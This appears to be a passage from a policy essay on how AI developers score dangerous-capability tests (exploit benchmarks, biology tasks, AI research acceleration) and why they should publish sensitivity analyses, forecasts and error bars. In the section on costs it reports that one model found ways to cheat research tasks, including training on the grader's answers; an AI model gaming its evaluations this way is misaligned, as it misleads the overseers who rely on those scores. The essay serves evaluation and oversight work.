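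Partial credit can make progress look less steady than strict scoring does. On the Firefox test, the share of attempts with at least partial success rises by 18 percentage points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, then by only 3 to Mythos 5, because it is close to its ceiling. The share with complete exploits rises more evenly, by 44 points and then 36. On OSS-Fuzz, an analyst who counted any success would rate Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as equal, although Mythos 5 produced complete exploits for three times as many targets. On CyScenarioBench, which tests long simulated operations, Opus 5 solved only 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.8.

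The jump on ExploitBench also appears only within the Opus line. Mythos 5, released the month before, did better, so the best available performance did not suddenly improve in July.

Strict scoring explains less of this rise than the simple formula for exact match would suggest. Opus 5 completed 63% of the steps. If every step had an independent 63% chance of success and a complete exploit needed all 16, the expected number of complete exploits in 410 attempts would be 0.3. Opus 5 produced 99, so its successes cluster, probably because it completes the exploit for some flaws and doesn't get very far on others. Averages over all 41 flaws cannot show whether Opus 5 improved on most of them or learned to handle one group of similar ones.

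### Partial scores as warning and complete exploits as harm

Partial scores can show progress while the strict score is still zero. Claude Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench but averaged 4.18 steps. A developer who counted only complete exploits would have seen 0, then 2, then 99.

But the developer could not have predicted the size of the rise from the partial score. Opus 4.8 completed 1.38 more steps than Sonnet 5 and produced 2 more exploits. A straight line through those two models, extended to the 10.14 steps that Opus 5 later completed, forecasts about 9 exploits. The developer would have correctly expected more exploits but underestimated the number by a factor of eleven. A line through Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 gives a much closer forecast of 116, but drawing it requires results from a model that is already past the rise.

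The case for the strict score is that only a complete exploit does the damage people fear. An attacker who gets 10 of 16 steps has usually gained little, and a crash alone is mostly a nuisance. Lee (2026), in *ExploitBench*, criticises earlier security benchmarks for counting a crash as a successful exploit. Wei makes the same point about addition, but the stakes are higher for exploits, where nobody can dismiss exact match as an arbitrary convention. If harm is roughly proportional to the number of working exploits, a 1.8-fold gain in steps really did bring a 50-fold gain in risk, even though the choice of metric created the jump in the score.

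The strict score is less decisive than this suggests, for two reasons. First, a complete exploit in a test is only part of a real attack. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so a real attacker would have to complete more steps, and the risk would start to rise at a higher level of ability than the score does.

Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. At Opus 4.8's rate of 0.5%, 200 independent attempts would give a 62% chance of at least one exploit. Attempts on the same flaw are not independent, so the true figure may be much lower, but an attacker who keeps trying could still benefit from a model whose score looks negligible. A report should therefore give both scores, the number of attempts and which defences were switched off.

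### From a score to a decision

Developers use such scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for several catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so the same choices arise in their reports.

The simplest way to base a decision on a score is a rule-out test, in which the developer picks tasks that any dangerous model would be able to do. If the model fails them, it is below the threshold, and if it passes, the developer has to look further. The pass mark matters most when a model scores close to it. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. A different random choice of attempts could easily have put the first score below 0.80.

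Rule-out tests are meant to show that a model is safely below a capability threshold, so they stop working once models pass them. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model beat the top human thresholds on Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, as the models just before it had. Anthropic therefore stopped relying on the scores, though it kept reporting them for comparison.

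Even while a test works, its result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. One of the research tasks asks a model to make a program run faster. Anthropic counts a 200-fold speed-up as equal to 8 hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours. With the standard scaffold (the software around the model), Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold, just short of the 8-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427-fold, well past the 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview, a newer model, reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold. That is about twice Opus 4.6's score with the same scaffold, but below Opus 4.6's score with the experimental one.

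The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, comes closer to a sensitivity check by reporting several outcomes side by side. It ran Opus 5 on simulated computer networks, including one that no model has fully broken into. On that network, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview ever had, but it completed fewer steps on average than either. Opus 5 therefore ranks first of the three by best attempt and last by average. The institute adds that scores would probably rise if each attempt had a larger budget than the 100 million tokens it allowed.

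Anthropic has run some checks of this kind too. When it found that almost every successful Firefox exploit by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, it removed them and repeated the test. Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, apparently because it no longer spent effort on those two flaws, which looked promising but which it could not exploit. The 250 attempts had therefore tested the use of very few flaws, but the check gave readers a reason to trust the ranking.

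Developers sometimes let their judgement override test scores. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model and did not cross the threshold for help with novel biological weapons. It based this partly on a 24-hour protein-design project, in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another. The project may well have been more realistic than the automated tests, but three runs are very little evidence.

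### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic's decision on automated AI research shows how indirectly such a judgement can relate to any score. Under the policy in force for Mythos Preview, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Only a speed-up caused by AI counts, because more staff or computing power could also raise the pace.

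The company treats its measure of overall progress as a rule-out test. Without any acceleration, there can be no acceleration caused by AI. Mythos Preview failed to rule it out, since the trend bent upwards at every breakpoint Anthropic tried. The card therefore gives four reasons why AI had not doubled the pace:

1. Staff who made the main advances said in interviews that they had no significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, because the details are secret.
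2. The trend reflects the models that helped to build Mythos Preview. The new model's own effect on later research was not yet visible.
3. Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but productivity does not translate one-for-one into progress.
4. Early reports that the model had made major research contributions shrank when staff followed them up.

If the second reason holds, the trend cannot be used either to implicate Mythos Preview or to clear it. The fourth reason has a selection problem, as Anthropic acknowledges. Staff followed up on the impressive claims and would not have noticed contributions that nobody reported.

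The third reason depends on a number that the report does not state. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to a power ε, so that making researchers u times as productive multiplies the pace by u^ε. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the reported fourfold gain, or about 40-fold. That implies ε = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, so a fourfold gain multiplies the pace by only 1.3. If ε were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace and cross the threshold. Nobody has measured ε well, so a report that relies on it should at least show the result for several values.

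According to the card, the factor that mattered most, more than any of the four reasons, was that staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing them. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so this time. If such a follow-up only ever lowers the count, it corrects errors in only one direction. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

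Outside reviewers have been less sure than Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its November review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

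*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less firm. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

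METR estimates that recent progress has been 1.9 times as fast as before, but this does not settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace. Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace, which is within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, interprets the same evidence as showing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed. The definition has also changed, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its changes.

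### What a standard would gain

If a developer had to publish every defensible analysis, readers could see how close a decision was. "Less than two" and "between 1.1 and 2.9, with most of the uncertainty in these choices" can both be honest, but a regulator would prepare differently for each. News reports tend to carry one number, as when AP (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If developers published a range, journalists could report it alongside such a figure.

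Making multiverse analysis standard would also leave developers less room to choose the most reassuring analysis, whether on purpose or not. The people who write these reports usually want to release the model, and they decide which scaffold counts as standard, which attempts to exclude and how to describe a value of 1.97. Each choice may be reasonable on its own, but together they can still bias the result in one direction.

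Much of a multiverse analysis needs no new tests. On ExploitBench, a developer has a record of which steps each attempt completed. The developer could set the pass mark anywhere from 1 to 16 steps, use either test condition, and take either the average or the best of five attempts, which gives 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 results per model from saved data. Leaving out each of the 41 flaws in turn would show whether a few of them produced the rise. The arithmetic is simple and would take an analyst perhaps a day.

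### What a standard would cost

New attempts require a lot of computation and human review. Anthropic allowed each ExploitBench attempt up to 12 hours, so 410 attempts could take up to 4,920 hours for one model and one scaffold. Ten scaffolds could take ten times as long. If the UK AI Security Institute made ten attempts on each of its three simulated networks, at 100 million tokens each, it would use up to 3 billion tokens before it varied anything. Attempts can run in parallel, but somebody has to inspect the results. In Anthropic's research tasks, Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat, including training on the grader's answers. Similar faults could occur under each additional specification.

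Time is a harder constraint. Before Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model might cause damage. A large multiverse analysis would not have fitted into those 24 hours. If a rule required the full analysis before any conclusion, a developer that had seen one alarming result could use the rule to justify waiting for the other 500. The rule would need to treat one credible alarming result as enough for temporary precautions while the rest of the analysis runs.

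Adding weak specifications to the analysis can also hide a dangerous capability. If three well-built scaffolds push a model past a threshold and the developer adds nine weak prompts that fail, the median result falls below the threshold. This biases the result downward, because weak elicitation always makes a model look less capable.

Confidentiality is a manageable problem. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of the company to protect information that could help competitors, but METR could still publish the range of its estimates. A range reveals little about how a company trains its models, and an outside reviewer with access to the data can confirm that the list of specifications is fair. The labels on the specifications may be more sensitive than the results, since they could reveal which internal benchmarks a company uses.

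The most serious objection to making multiverse analysis standard is that it would miss the most important part of the decision. Anthropic's conclusion on AI research rested mainly on its staff's impressions, which analysts can't rerun under 64 specifications. Mowshowitz complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, though he thinks most of the decisions are good. A specification curve for a score that nobody relies on could make such a report look more rigorous than it is. The standard would help only where a number substantially affects the decision, and it would have to require developers to identify those numbers.

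### Other ways to keep an analysis honest

Preregistration answers a complaint that multiverse analysis does not. Mowshowitz asks what biology score would have made Anthropic declare the next threshold crossed, and a developer could state that score before testing. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale with an RNA-design task. It found that two new measures separated recent models better and reported them, but it kept using its original measures and cutoffs, so it didn't change its criteria after seeing the results. However, tests become outdated quickly. A plan registered in January may refer to tasks that every model passes by June, and a new ability may need a test that nobody had planned.

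Error bars are the easiest addition, and readers should expect them in every report. If the 250 Firefox attempts were independent, Opus 5's 52.4% would have a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. But the attempts came in 50 groups of five, each group with its own starting point. If the five attempts in a group always had the same result, the interval would widen to about 14 points either way. Even that is too narrow for models that rely on the same two flaws throughout. Error bars cover only chance variation under one set of choices, so they can't replace a sensitivity check.

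Independent reanalysis is better at finding choices that the developer did not notice or did not want to discuss. With its access, METR arrived at the figure of 1.97 and found a plausible crossing of the early warning threshold. The review took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, which is fast for research but slow for a warning. It came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered, when newer ones were already in use.

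Reanalyses also depend on analysts' choices. Kwa (2026) started from a public figure that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It estimated, under several economic models, that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The models all assume that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. Even if output did double, the pace of progress would rise by only 14% with the ε of 0.19 implied by Anthropic's estimate.

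Of these methods, only forecasts made before testing measure how surprising a result was, which is the part of an emergence claim that matters for preparation. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because these expectations were on record, the later estimate of about 1.9 counts as a surprise. A developer could do this for every dangerous-capability test with almost no extra work by writing down an expected score and a range before the first run, then publishing both with the result. Repeated misses in the same direction would show that its planning was too slow, whatever the shape of the curve.

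Of these methods, forecasts and error bars should come first because they take almost no extra work. A small multiverse analysis of saved data is a reasonable next requirement whenever a report claims a sudden jump or uses a score to rule out a danger. Independent review is worth the effort for the few decisions that could lead to a catastrophe.

### Whether to follow the typical result or the worst

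Specifications can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace of progress show a disagreement of this kind, because the central estimate is just under a doubling and the highest is well above it. A company would conclude that the pace has doubled if it followed the worst-case specification, but not if it followed the typical one.

A safeguard is worth having even against an unlikely danger if the loss it would prevent is much larger than its cost. If it costs C and would prevent a loss of H, it is worth having when the probability of danger is above C/H, which is 2% when H is 50 times C. The share of specifications above a threshold is not a probability, but waiting for the median specification to cross the threshold is like requiring a 50% probability of danger, which is far too high for a catastrophic risk.

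Always following the worst result has a different fault, because the highest of many noisy results is partly luck. Suppose a model has a true score of 40%, the pass mark is 50% and the standard error is 5 points. A single test would wrongly place the model above the mark about 2% of the time, but the highest of 20 independent tests would do so about 37% of the time. Specifications that share data are not fully independent, so the true rate would be lower. Even so, a developer that triggers its strictest safeguards at every such result will soon stop taking them seriously.

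How to handle a choice should depend on who makes it in real life. Attackers choose their own prompts, scaffolds and number of attempts, and they will keep whatever works. For elicitation, the best result testers can obtain is therefore the right one to use, provided it holds up on fresh attempts. Anthropic already does part of this on its biology tests, where it reports the highest score from any version of the model, including one without safeguards. But attackers don't choose the breakpoint of a trend line or the benchmarks in an index, so there is no special reason to believe the worst specification. For these analytic choices, a decision rule fixed in advance, with a margin for uncertainty, makes more sense.

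In a multiverse analysis, a developer should first take the maximum score over elicitation choices, then show how that maximum varies with the analytic choices. This keeps weak prompts from diluting the result, because a failed prompt does not lower a maximum.

### What the law asks for

The rules on frontier AI mostly require disclosure and leave the choice of statistical methods to the developer. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance with the EU AI Act, comes closest to calling for a sensitivity analysis. It calls for valid, reproducible evaluations that elicit a model's full capabilities, and for safety margins that allow for uncertainty. A multiverse analysis would be one way to justify the size of a margin, but the code does not prescribe it. Companies send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, which eases the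 problem of confidential data.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It does not specify how they should analyse test scores. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, and an auditor could reasonably ask which analyses a developer ran but left out of its report.

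California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they set and assess their thresholds, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. It does not require them to show how the results change under other methods, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that ran a dozen analyses and published only the most reassuring one might have trouble relying on that exception.
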